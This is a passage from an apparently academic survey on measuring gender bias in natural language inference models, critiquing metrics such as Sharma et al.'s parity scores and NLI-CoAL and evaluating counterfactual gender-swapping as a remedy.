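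The comparison is harder to control when the premises are photos instead of text, because finding two photos that differ only in the people's gender is harder than swapping two words. The gender labels are also less certain. In the captioning study, annotators disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces and people whose looks go against a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

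## Male and female versions of one hypothesis, and training on gender-swapped text

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, gave a model each premise twice, once with the hypothesis "This text talks about a male occupation" and once with "This text talks about a female occupation". They compared the model's answers only with each other, as the gender parity score does. The occupation-gender pairs and the Winogender schemas instead compare a model's answers with a correct label.

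The premises each name one of 38 occupations and come from existing NLI datasets, so they are more varied than template sentences. Sharma and colleagues tested each model on one set of premises from the corpus used to fine-tune it (in-distribution) and another from two datasets not used to fine-tune it, ANLI and QNLI (out-of-distribution). They kept sentences of at most ten words and removed any with gendered words or names, since names also affected the models' answers. For rare occupations, they took sentences about common ones and changed the occupation. For example, they reused "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park" as a sentence about a teacher.

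The hypotheses follow work by Wenpeng Yin and colleagues, who used entailment to classify texts. Two variants replace "talks about" with "speaks of" or "mentions".

### Three scores without a neutral answer

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether a model finds a hypothesis definitely true or definitely false. They therefore discarded the neutral score and applied the softmax to the other two:

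$$P=\frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_C}}$$

The answer is entailment if $P$ is above 0.5 and contradiction if it is below. Let $P_f$ and $P_m$ be the values for the female and male hypotheses. Over $N$ premises, the three scores are

$$S=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{same answer to both}] \qquad \Delta P=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|P_{f,i}-P_{m,i}\right| \qquad B=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[P_{\text{stereotyped},i}>P_{\text{other},i}]$$

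S is the percentage of premises with the same answer for both genders, and ΔP is the average gap in entailment probability, in percentage points. B is the percentage of premises for which the hypothesis with the occupation's stereotypical gender gets the higher probability.

Suppose the premise is about the nurse on the bench. With the female hypothesis, a model assigns 0.06 to entailment, 0.90 to neutral and 0.04 to contradiction. With neutral excluded, $P_f$ is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60. With the male hypothesis, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.90 and 0.07, so $P_m$ is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.30. With neutral excluded, the answer is therefore entailment for the female hypothesis and contradiction for the male one, and the stereotyped female version scores 30 points higher. The table adds three more invented premises.

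| Occupation | Stereotype | $P_f$ | $P_m$ | Same answer? | Gap | Stereotyped version higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | female | 0.60 | 0.30 | no | 30 | yes |
| driver | male | 0.55 | 0.75 | yes | 20 | yes |
| carpenter | male | 0.20 | 0.40 | yes | 20 | yes |
| librarian | female | 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 10 | no |

S is 2/4, or 50 percent; ΔP is (30 + 20 + 20 + 10) / 4 = 20 points; and B is 3/4, or 75 percent. An unbiased model would have an S of 100 and a ΔP of 0. If a model's gaps had nothing to do with stereotypes, B would be around 50. Sharma and colleagues advise reading B together with ΔP, because a tiny gap affects B as much as a large one.

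S has a similar weakness. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as different answers, while 0.99 and 0.51 count as the same.

### Results for six models

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and BART on each corpus. BART's pretraining task was to restore damaged text. The table shows the in-distribution results.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | S | ΔP | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
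| SNLI | BERT | 50.97 | 43.02 | 70.05 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 72.13 | 27.23 | 77.79 |
| SNLI | BART | 61.17 | 34.90 | 74.00 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 71.89 | 24.09 | 69.79 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 64.35 | 21.85 | 65.12 |
| MultiNLI | BART | 85.58 | 16.29 | 66.82 |

All six models usually favored the stereotyped version, and the out-of-distribution results were similar, with B between 64.5 and 73.8. Sharma and colleagues call BERT the most biased of the three, and it has the largest ΔP on every set. They also say it has the lowest S in almost all cases, which is wrong because RoBERTa's S is lower on both MultiNLI sets.

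They also conclude that models trained on SNLI are more biased than models trained on MultiNLI. Dev and colleagues' neutral-based scores showed more bias in the MultiNLI models, because those models hardly ever predicted neutral. A test that discards the neutral score can't detect how rarely a model predicts neutral.

Sharma and colleagues then compared the models' average gap for each occupation with the difference between men's and women's shares of that occupation in 2019 US labor statistics. They report that the two follow similar trends. Gaps were larger for jobs held mostly by women, such as nurse and housekeeper, than for designer, attendant and accountant, which are more evenly split between men and women.

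They show this in charts and give no correlation coefficient. They also used the absolute gap, which ignores direction, so a model that strongly associated nursing with men would match the statistics just as well as one that strongly associated it with women.

### What the scores measure

The model in the nurse example gave neutral a probability of 90 percent for both hypotheses. In ordinary use it would have answered neutral each time, yet it counts as biased on all three scores. Dropping the neutral score magnifies small differences in the remaining probability, so a model could be perfect by Fraction Neutral and still have an S of zero.

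The scores are still evidence of what a model associates with an occupation. In that respect they resemble intrinsic measures, even though they come from the output of a fine-tuned model. But they don't show how often someone using the model would see a wrong label.

The correct label is unclear because the hypothesis is about the occupation, not the person. If "a female occupation" means one that mostly women do, the hypothesis is true of nursing and false of carpentry, and a model that answers accordingly is factually correct. If it means that the worker in the sentence is a woman, the correct label is neutral, which the scoring excludes. One could also argue that occupations have no gender and reject both hypotheses. B can't distinguish a model that reflects labor statistics from one that infers the gender of the nurse on the bench without justification.

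B also reflects both stereotypes and a general preference for one gender. For BERT trained on SNLI, B was 98.19 for male-dominated occupations but only 37.22 for female-dominated ones. Assuming no exact ties, the male version must have scored higher for the other 62.78 percent of premises about female-dominated occupations. The table converts the published scores for all six models in the same way.

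| Fine-tuned on | Model | Male version higher, male-dominated jobs | Male version higher, female-dominated jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 98.19% | 62.78% | 35.41 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 83.33% | 28.67% | 54.66 |
| SNLI | BART | 89.14% | 43.67% | 45.47 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 95.23% | 59.89% | 35.34 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 94.85% | 69.56% | 25.29 |
| MultiNLI | BART | 90.47% | 60.78% | 29.69 |

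Sharma and colleagues interpret their figures as showing greater bias for male-dominated occupations. A simpler explanation is that most of these models favour "male" whatever the job, much as Dawkins's GloVe model treated "a person" as a man. The last column is better evidence of stereotypes, because a constant preference for "male" would make it zero. It is well above zero for every model, so all of them show stereotyping, and RoBERTa trained on SNLI shows the most.

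The list of occupations may explain some of the apparent lean towards "male". It classes accountants, auditors, designers, writers, editors and tailors as female, so a model that associates accountants with men would get a lower B. The test has no premises about "a person", which would have measured the general preference directly.

The sets also seem slightly unbalanced. Sharma and colleagues describe 1,900 in-distribution premises and 19 occupations for each gender, but their percentages fit 1,050 premises about male-dominated jobs and 900 about female-dominated ones. If so, a model that always preferred "male" would have a B of about 54.

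### The same question in other words

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other forms of hypothesis. One quotes the whole premise, as in "'Accountants are coming' mentions a male profession". The other repeats only the occupation, as in "A male profession, accountant, is spoken of". The table gives the range across the six models.

| Hypothesis | ΔP, in-distribution | B, in-distribution | B, out-of-distribution |
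|---|---|---|---|
| "This text talks about ..." | 16.3–43.0 | 65.1–77.8 | 64.5–73.8 |
| Quotes the premise | 12.0–23.3 | 48.8–54.2 | 55.8–61.2 |
| Repeats the occupation | 22.6–31.3 | 48.3–52.9 | 58.5–70.9 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that significant bias remains. The gap between the genders remains, but on the in-distribution sets B is close to 50, so the gap no longer follows the stereotypes. A difference between "male" and "female" that is unrelated to occupation is a much weaker finding than the one in the main experiment.

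B stays higher on the out-of-distribution sets, and the reason is unclear. Some of those scores are also doubtful, because the three SNLI models have the same published B scores (55.84, 61.18 and 57.89) as the three MultiNLI models for the hypotheses that quote the premise. This looks like a copying error.

Dev and colleagues' test is just as sensitive to wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, ran it on RoBERTa trained on SNLI and compared Fraction Neutral for female and male hypotheses. With the original template, the score was 11.4 percentage points lower for women. When they put both sentences into the passive without changing the meaning, as in "A bagel was eaten by an accountant", the apparent bias reversed and the score was 17.5 points higher for women.

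This comparison mainly measures a general preference for one gender over the other. A model that mislabeled every pair in line with the stereotypes would have a Fraction Neutral of zero for both men and women, so the comparison would show no difference.

*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) examined Fraction Neutral itself in five models by adding a clause such as "who came in the afternoon" to both sentences, or by negating both verbs. The added clause raised one RoBERTa model's neutral answers from 15.3 to 30.3 percent but left ELMo's almost unchanged. Negation cut ELMo's from 41.6 to 13.4 percent, which put it below the RoBERTa model it had originally outscored by a wide margin. Selvam and colleagues describe ELMo's drop as a reduction in measured bias, but fewer neutral answers mean more bias on this test.

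The scores also depend on which occupations are tested. When Selvam and colleagues repeatedly drew a random tenth of the 164 occupations, the scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking could change from one draw to the next. Larger samples gave steadier results. Sharma and colleagues used 38 occupations, nearly a quarter as many as the full list, so a different selection might well have changed their scores.

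### How gender swapping works

Sharma and colleagues also tested gender swapping, often called counterfactual data augmentation, as a remedy. They took the training sentences that mention occupations, swapped the gendered words using a dictionary of opposites such as "he" and "she", and trained the models on the original data plus the altered copies. If the corpus had more male engineers than female ones, the copies would even out the numbers.

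The method takes little effort and doesn't require changing the model, but simple word replacement can go wrong. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". Names are also a problem, because swapping "Mary likes her mother" produces the strange sentence "Mary likes his father". The review describes a version that replaces names with neutral codes such as "E1". English pronouns also don't match one to one, since "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him".

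Some newer methods try to produce more natural text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gendered words, then use Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) to rewrite the sentence with more context. They discard the rewrites for which the smaller model's uncertainty is highest, for example the top 30 percent. They report that this reduces gender bias without the loss of language ability that plain swapping often causes.

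A more basic limitation for NLI is that swapping the gendered words in both the premise and the hypothesis keeps the original label, even if it was wrong. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) illustrate a biased label with a training pair in which "A nurse is walking" is labeled as entailing "A woman is walking", although the correct label is neutral. Swapping adds a copy with the hypothesis "A man is walking", also labeled entailment. The model then learns to give the same wrong answer for both genders. Gender swapping can therefore improve S and ΔP without making neutral answers more common.

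### Before and after swapping

The next table compares the in-distribution scores from the original and the enlarged training sets.

| Fine-tuned on | Model | S | ΔP | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 50.97 → 57.17 | 43.02 → 35.02 | 70.05 → 67.02 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 72.13 → 51.53 | 27.23 → 34.02 | 77.79 → 67.79 |
| SNLI | BART | 61.17 → 61.89 | 34.90 → 31.71 | 74.00 → 72.76 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 71.89 → 87.48 | 24.09 → 14.60 | 69.79 → 72.07 |
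| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 64.35 → 65.58 | 21.85 → 20.98 | 65.12 → 67.69 |
| MultiNLI | BART | 85.58 → 75.33 | 16.29 → 21.32 | 66.82 → 70.67 |

BERT clearly improved. Its ΔP fell by 8 points on SNLI and 9.5 on MultiNLI, and by about 11 points on each of the out-of-distribution sets. General accuracy barely changed for any model, and the largest loss was 0.7 points.

In the table, RoBERTa and BART improved on six of their twelve combined in-distribution comparisons and got worse on the other six, and the out-of-distribution sets show the same even split. These results don't support Sharma and colleagues' claim that the two models also improved slightly on most metrics. RoBERTa's ΔP rose by almost 7 points on SNLI, where its S fell by more than 20, and BART got worse on all three scores on MultiNLI.

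B rose for all three models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. BERT's gaps between the genders shrank, but a slightly larger share of them followed the stereotype.

Small changes like these may be noise, because Sharma and colleagues report only one result for each setting. In *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) trained the same kinds of model five times each. They found that the average probability of neutral on Dev and colleagues' test varied widely between runs, even with almost two million test pairs.

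### Is pretraining to blame?

Sharma and colleagues infer from the weak results for RoBERTa and BART that these models' bias comes from their pretraining text rather than the NLI data, but this doesn't follow. If pretraining were the whole cause, balancing the NLI data should have made little difference, yet it made some scores much worse. BERT was also pretrained on general text, and training on gender-swapped data helped it. Swapping also preserves biased labels, which could explain why a model stays biased.

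A more direct test is to swap genders in the general text and leave the NLI data unchanged. Lauscher and colleagues did this with English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using 193 pairs of gendered terms and about 105 million sentences. They added small layers called adapters to BERT and trained only those on the text. Then they fine-tuned the whole model on MultiNLI and ran Dev and colleagues' test.

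| Model | Fraction Neutral | MultiNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.010 | 84.8% |
| Larger BERT, pretrained from scratch on gender-swapped text | 0.120 | 85.5% |
| BERT with debiasing adapters, everything fine-tuned | 0.127 | 84.1% |
| BERT with debiasing adapters, frozen during fine-tuning | 0.557 | 81.3% |

Even pretraining from scratch on gender-swapped text left 88 percent of the answers wrong. Lauscher and colleagues found that their adapters kept much of their benefit after fine-tuning on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs but had lost most of it by 25,000, an effect they call "fairness forgetting".

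To prevent it, they froze BERT and the debiasing adapters and learned the NLI task in a second set of adapters. Fraction Neutral rose to 0.557, while accuracy fell by about 3 points. This is the best result for gender swapping on the NLI test, but the comparison lacks a control that uses frozen BERT and a task adapter without debiasing. That model might also answer neutral more often, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the swapped text.

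Kaneko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with seven encoders and three debiasing methods, including training on gender-swapped news commentary. All three methods reduced bias on intrinsic measures. But after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the debiased models often showed a larger difference in Fraction Neutral between male and female sentences than the original models. In two models they tracked, the difference grew during fine-tuning.

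They attribute this partly to MultiNLI's vocabulary, which has 139,575 masculine words and only 55,588 feminine ones. But the bias would probably grow somewhat even with perfectly balanced data. A model that has only just started to learn NLI can't apply its existing associations to the task consistently, so they may become visible only as it improves. Gender-swapping the NLI data would also correct the imbalance in word counts, but Sharma and colleagues' mixed results suggest that this isn't enough.

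Work outside NLI gives better evidence for the role of pretraining. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gendered pronouns in pretraining documents that mention stereotyped professions. This narrowed the accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it, for models of two sizes and for both male and female stereotypes. So the pretraining text contributes to the bias, and the NLI experiments suggest that fine-tuning then restores or adds some of it.

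If that is right, a model that performs the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning, should keep more of its original bias or fairness. In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) compared prompting with fine-tuning in eight small language models. The correlations between three intrinsic bias measures and bias on an NLI test were 0.19, 0.15 and −0.02 after fine-tuning, and 0.39, 0.44 and 0.35 with prompts. The correlations were higher with prompts, as expected, but with only eight models, even a correlation of 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

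They also compared gender swapping with prompts that asked for unbiased answers or included counterfactual examples. When the methods removed about the same amount of bias, swapping reduced the models' task performance more than prompting did. Prompting doesn't remove the underlying associations, though. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed less occupational bias when it reasoned step by step, but its remaining bias still correlated at 0.97 or more with the pretrained model's bias.

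## Separating stereotype from ordinary error in three languages

Fraction Neutral doesn't separate stereotypical errors from ordinary ones, such as the answer that "The nurse is playing tennis" contradicts "The woman is playing tennis". Counting contradictions wouldn't separate them either, because contradiction becomes the stereotypical answer if the hypothesis is "The man is playing tennis". So Anantaprayoon and colleagues sorted their test pairs by stereotype before counting labels. They call the method NLI-CoAL, for "considering all labels", and built versions in English, Japanese and Chinese.

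### Sorting the pairs

The English occupations come from a list that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) published with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, a study of word vectors. Each word has two scores between −1 (female) and +1 (male), one for whether it is gendered by definition and one for its stereotype. Anantaprayoon and colleagues call an occupation stereotypical if its definition score is between −0.5 and 0.5 and its stereotype score is outside that range. Of the 271 occupations they selected, 13 are stereotypically female (such as nurse and librarian), 87 are stereotypically male (such as surgeon and mechanic) and 171 are neither.

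| Set | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer expected from a biased model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis. | The woman is playing tennis. | entailment | 1,000 |
| Anti-stereotypical | The nurse is playing tennis. | The man is playing tennis. | contradiction | 1,000 |
| Non-stereotypical | The accountant is playing tennis. | The man is playing tennis. | entailment or contradiction | 3,420 |

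These sentences come from photo captions that people wrote, whereas Dev and colleagues generated theirs from word lists. The chosen captions mention a man or a woman but not both, such as one about a person skiing alone. In the premise, an occupation replaces the gendered word, and the hypothesis uses "man" or "woman". Ten captions, two gendered words and 271 occupations make 5,420 pairs. The Chinese version has 5,320 because some translated occupations were duplicates.

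Captions are more natural than "The driver owns a cabinet", but ten is a small number, and a caption can give the person's gender away. Anantaprayoon and colleagues give "A man with a white beard is walking" as an example that is hard to filter out. One of their English captions describes somebody and a "young boy" playing a video game. A model that predicts contradiction whenever it finds opposite gender words might do so here because the premise contains "boy" and the hypothesis contains "woman", whatever the occupation.

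### The bias score

Let $e$, $c$ and $n$ be the shares of pairs that a model labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, with the subscripts $p$, $a$ and $n$ for the pro-, anti- and non-stereotypical sets. The score averages the three shares that a biased model should raise:

$$s=\frac{e_p+c_a+(1-n_n)}{3}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more bias. The English version of RoBERTa-large gave these answers:

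| Set | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | 0.910 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.517 |
| Non-stereotypical | 0.425 | 0.119 | 0.456 |

Its score is (0.910 + 0.430 + 0.544) / 3 = 0.628. The formula leaves out the errors that go against the stereotype (0.004 and 0.053).

On the non-stereotypical set, however, every answer other than neutral counts as bias, which is what Anantaprayoon and colleagues object to in Fraction Neutral. A model that picked labels at random would therefore score (1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.444 despite having no stereotypes.

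### Models with a known amount of bias

The team checked the score on models whose bias they had set themselves. They took BERT models already trained for NLI and fine-tuned them on 30,000 pairs. Half the pairs were about non-stereotypical occupations and had the correct label, neutral. The other half had wrong labels. Some of these followed the stereotype, so that "nurse" entailed "woman" and contradicted "man", and the rest reversed it.

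The bias rate $r$ is the share of the wrong labels that follow the stereotype. At a rate of 0.3, for example, 4,500 labels follow it and 10,500 reverse it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues raised $r$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and calculated how closely each measure rose with it. They flipped Fraction Neutral for this comparison so that a higher value means more bias.

| Language | Correlation with NLI-CoAL | Correlation with the neutral-only score |
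|---|---|---|
| English | 0.999 | −0.263 |
| Japanese | 1.000 | none, because the score never changed |
| Chinese | 0.997 | −0.535 |

The paper marks −0.263 as statistically significant but not −0.535, which can't be right if both figures come from the same eleven bias rates.

The gap between the two measures follows almost directly from the design. The test used the same 30 occupations as the training pairs. A model that had memorized its labels would have $e_p=r$, $c_a=r$ and $n_n=1$, so its NLI-CoAL score would be $2r/3$, which is linear in $r$. With three test sets of equal size, two thirds of its answers would be non-neutral at every bias rate, so the neutral-only score could hardly change.

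Anantaprayoon and colleagues concede that, with so few sentence patterns and occupations, any measure might get a nearly perfect correlation. They still think the check is enough to show that their score excludes unbiased errors better than the older one. The same team had run a similar check for a Japanese conference paper, *下流タスクでの日本語事前学習モデルの性別バイアスの評価* ("Evaluating gender bias in Japanese pretrained models on downstream tasks"; Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023), where the rank correlations were 0.820 for the new score and −0.114 for the neutral-only one.

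The check shows that the formula can distinguish stereotypes from reversed stereotypes, but ordinary errors rarely look like reversed stereotypes. A weak model is more likely to overuse one label, and none of the training mixtures would have produced a model like that.

### Results in English and Japanese

The team then tested 14 ordinary models. They fine-tuned the English models on SNLI, the Japanese models on JSNLI (a machine translation of SNLI), and the Chinese models on OCNLI (which has original Chinese sentences).

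The table gives both scores for each model, followed by three figures calculated from the published shares. "Entailment gap" is $e_p-e_a$, how much more common entailment is on pro-stereotypical pairs than on anti-stereotypical ones. "Contradiction gap" is $c_a-c_p$, how much more common contradiction is on anti-stereotypical pairs than on pro-stereotypical ones. The last column gives the share of all wrong answers on these two sets that follow the stereotype.

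| Model | NLI-CoAL | Neutral-only | Entailment gap | Contradiction gap | Errors that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | | | |
| DistilBERT | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.779 | 0.557 | 91.2% |
| BERT-large | 0.649 | 0.618 | 0.622 | 0.715 | 96.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.628 | 0.601 | 0.857 | 0.426 | 95.9% |
| BERT-base | 0.621 | 0.596 | 0.779 | 0.484 | 95.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.464 | 0.413 | 0.449 | 0.563 | 95.5% |
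| **Japanese** | | | | | |
| Waseda RoBERTa | 0.563 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.567 | 93.8% |
| Laboro DistilBERT | 0.535 | 0.633 | 0.435 | 0.367 | 82.2% |
| Tohoku BERT (characters) | 0.503 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.396 | 89.7% |
| Tohoku BERT (word pieces) | 0.360 | 0.346 | 0.311 | 0.388 | 89.6% |
| Bandai DistilBERT | 0.301 | 0.368 | 0.218 | 0.126 | 74.5% |
| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.634 | 0.938 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 50.8% |
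| RoBERTa-base | 0.579 | 0.869 | 0.001 | −0.023 | 49.4% |
| BERT-base | 0.554 | 0.839 | −0.005 | −0.043 | 48.6% |
| BERT-base (whole-word masking) | 0.336 | 0.508 | −0.003 | −0.056 | 47.4% |

The objection to Fraction Neutral matters little for the English models. More than nine in ten of their errors on stereotyped occupations follow the stereotype, so counting all errors gives nearly the same result as counting only those that do. Both scores rank the five models in the same order.

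The choice of measure matters more for the Japanese models. Laboro's DistilBERT is the most biased of the five by the neutral-only score and the second most biased by NLI-CoAL. Both measures may rank it too high. It labeled 45.6 percent of the non-stereotypical pairs as contradictions, which suggests a general tendency towards that label, and both of its gaps are smaller than those of the character-based Tohoku model.

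Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the differences among Japanese models. One is how a model splits text. The two Tohoku models both learned from Japanese Wikipedia, but the one that reads single characters scored higher than the one that reads word pieces. The other is the pretraining text, which may also matter. Laboro's and Waseda's models, whose pretraining text included Common Crawl web pages, had the two highest scores, and Bandai's, which learned from Wikipedia, had the lowest. The team leaves both ideas as hypotheses, and one or two models of each kind, from different developers, would hardly be enough to confirm them.

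The English scores are mostly higher than the Japanese ones, but this is weak evidence that English models are more biased, because each language has its own ten captions and the stereotype ratings are American.

### The Chinese models

The larger Chinese RoBERTa labeled 94.3 percent of the pro-stereotypical pairs, 96.8 percent of the anti-stereotypical pairs and 92.0 percent of the non-stereotypical pairs as contradictions. It therefore predicts a contradiction for almost every occupation, whether the person is described as a man or a woman. Yet its bias score is (0.008 + 0.968 + 0.925) / 3 = 0.634, slightly above the 0.628 of the English RoBERTa-large.

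The formula can give the same score to a model that follows stereotypes and one that ignores them. A model that always answered contradiction would score (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. A model that followed every stereotype but correctly answered neutral about accountants would also score (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667.

Comparing the sets with each other easily separates the two RoBERTa models. If a model's contradictions come from stereotypes, they should become more common when the hypothesis changes from the expected gender to the unexpected one. In the English model, the contradiction rate rises by 0.426, from 0.004 to 0.430. In the Chinese model, it rises by 0.025, from 0.943 to 0.968, and in the other three Chinese models it falls.

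The Japanese paper had already proposed a comparison of this kind, which treats stereotypical errors as dominant if $e_p>e_a$ and $c_a>c_p$. All five Japanese models meet both conditions. The English version of the paper doesn't use this test. The size of the gaps must also count, because the larger Chinese RoBERTa meets both conditions by only 0.006 and 0.025. The average of the two gaps would be a better score than $s$. It is 0.64 for the English RoBERTa-large, 0.02 for the Chinese one, and zero for any model that gives the same mix of answers to both sets.

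Anantaprayoon and colleagues noticed the problem with the Chinese models. They call the bias trend in these models indecisive and present the case as an advantage of their method, because three of the models have neutral-only scores above 0.8 and their NLI-CoAL scores are lower. But a score of 0.634 doesn't look indecisive next to the English results. The full breakdown of the models' answers reveals the problem, and anyone could also publish that breakdown alongside Fraction Neutral.

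Their explanation is that OCNLI has relatively few examples with gendered words, so the models may not have learned how to draw inferences about gender. Mistranslated occupations may also have contributed. The Chinese list gives 棒球 (baseball) for "ballplayer", 唱片 (phonograph record) for "disc jockey" and 机械 (machinery) for "mechanic". If the premise is about a baseball that smiles at the camera, contradiction is a defensible label for a sentence about a man. But mistranslations could explain only part of the result, since most of the words in the paper's examples do refer to people and the larger RoBERTa predicted contradiction for nearly everything.

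### A preference for "man"

Another kind of error, assuming that everyone is a man, could be mistaken for a stereotype in both the score and the gaps. Because 87 of the 100 stereotyped occupations are male, 87 percent of the pro-stereotypical hypotheses contain "man" and 87 percent of the anti-stereotypical ones contain "woman". A model that made this error would answer entailment to every "man" hypothesis and contradiction to every "woman" hypothesis. Its NLI-CoAL score would be (0.87 + 0.87 + 1) / 3 = 0.913, and both gaps would be 0.74, even though it makes no distinction between occupations.

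This possibility is real. Dawkins found a model that treated "a person" as a man, and most of the models that Sharma and colleagues tested favored "male" even for jobs the researchers classed as female. The check with known bias rates couldn't reveal the problem because it used ten female and ten male occupations.

The imaginary model would follow the stereotype for the 87 male occupations and go against it for the 13 female ones, so 87 percent of its errors would be stereotypical. No model whose answers ignore the occupation can exceed that figure on these sets. All five English models do, with 91.2 to 96.5 percent in the last column of the results table, so they must treat at least some female occupations differently from male ones. Three of the Japanese models also exceed it. The lower figures for Laboro's model (82.2 percent) and Bandai's (74.5 percent) could come from a general preference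 for "man", although they don't rule out stereotypes.

It would be better to report the female and male occupations separately, or to use equal numbers of each. With equal numbers, both gaps would be zero for a model that treats everyone as a man. The non-stereotypical set could also measure this preference directly, since it pairs every premise with both "man" and "woman", but the published results combine the two.

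### "Businessman" among the neutral occupations

The rule for sorting occupations puts every word that isn't stereotypical in the non-stereotypical set. That includes words that are gendered by definition, because a definition score beyond 0.5 in either direction excludes a word from the two stereotyped groups. At least one such word, "businessman", is among the examples of neutral occupations in the paper's appendix, next to "accountant" and "lawyer". Bolukbasi and colleagues give "businessman" as a standard example of a gender-specific word.

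Neutral is the wrong answer for "businessman". "The businessman is skiing" entails "The man is skiing" and contradicts "The woman is skiing", so a model that gets all 20 pairs right receives the maximum penalty. This has little effect on the score, since one occupation out of 171 can add at most 0.002. Ten such words could add about 0.02, which wouldn't change the English results but could reverse the order of RoBERTa-large and BERT-base, which are 0.007 apart.

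The translations also change the right answer. The Japanese list has 実業者 and the Chinese list has 工商业家, and neither word specifies a man, so the right answer for this entry is entailment or contradiction in English but neutral in Japanese and Chinese.

The 0.5 threshold causes a milder form of the same problem. An occupation can fall short of it and still have a gender association for people and for models. Sharma and colleagues classed accountants as female, Dev and colleagues used the accountant as an example of someone assumed to be a man, and NLI-CoAL counts the word as neutral. When a model infers that an accountant is a man, it may well be following a stereotype that is not reflected in the ratings.

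### American stereotypes in translation

Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the ratings, ten for each word, from workers in the United States because they thought stereotypes depended heavily on culture. Anantaprayoon and colleagues translated the words but kept the ratings. They acknowledge that the ratings may not reflect present-day stereotypes or those of societies that don't speak English.

"Caretaker" is one of the 13 female occupations in English, presumably because people think of someone who cares for others. The Japanese translation, 管理人, usually means the superintendent of a building, and the Chinese one, 看守, means a guard or jailer. If a Japanese model infers that a building superintendent is a man, NLI-CoAL counts this as an error against the stereotype. With only 13 female occupations, a few such words could noticeably change the results for women.

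Research on other languages also suggests that ratings don't transfer well between languages. *'Since Lawyers are Males..'* (2024), a study of Hindi text generated by language models, gives the example of "sahayak", which Hindi speakers typically associate with a man, although its English translation, "assistant", is associated with women. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) compared English and Spanish word vectors. "Nurse" and "mathematician" had the same gender association in both languages, but "chef" had opposite ones. The rank correlation across all the occupations was 0.45, which is a clear relationship but far too weak to justify using one language's ratings for another.

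Using translated words can also hide bias. Malik, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, measured how strongly Hindi word vectors associate science with men and the arts with women. With word lists translated from English, the standard association score was 0.27, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). With words that Hindi speakers commonly use, it rose to 1.13 (p = 0.02). The lower Japanese scores on NLI-CoAL may have a similar cause, although nobody seems to have tested this with occupations rated by Japanese speakers.

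### When the grammar states the gender

In English, Japanese and Chinese, a writer can mention a nurse playing tennis without indicating the nurse's gender. This is harder in many other languages. In Hindi, as Malik and colleagues explain, the verb can show the gender of its subject, so "went" is "gaya" for a man and "gayi" for a woman. Some adjectives and job titles also change. For example, a male teacher is an "adhyapak" and a female teacher is an "adhyapika".

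An occupation-gender pair doesn't work when translated into a language whose verbs agree with the subject's gender. In Hindi, the premise that the doctor went home has to use either "gayi" or "gaya". With "gayi", the doctor is a woman, so the premise entails the hypothesis about a woman and contradicts the one about a man. With "gaya", the doctor is a man, unless the writer is using the masculine form for a person of unknown gender. A test would need sentences in which nothing agrees with the subject in gender, or it would have to measure whether a model overlooks the gender that the grammar marks. Hindi pronouns don't show gender, so Winogender's method of swapping "he" and "she" would have no equivalent.

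Malik and colleagues tested only word and sentence vectors. They note that a shortage of robust Hindi models and task-specific word lists kept them from measuring bias in a model's answers. NLI tests appear to be rare for languages in which nouns, verbs or adjectives mark a person's gender. The Swedish test by Adesam and Bouma is at most a partial exception, since Swedish nouns have grammatical gender but modern standard Swedish doesn't divide them into masculine and feminine.

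The Swedish test goes beyond the two genders of NLI-CoAL by including the neutral pronoun "hen". Anantaprayoon and colleagues say their own method needs to be extended to nonbinary gender, but their way of sorting pairs makes this difficult. The ratings run from female to male and don't show which occupations people associate with nonbinary workers, so a pair about a nonbinary worker can't be classed as pro- or anti-stereotypical.

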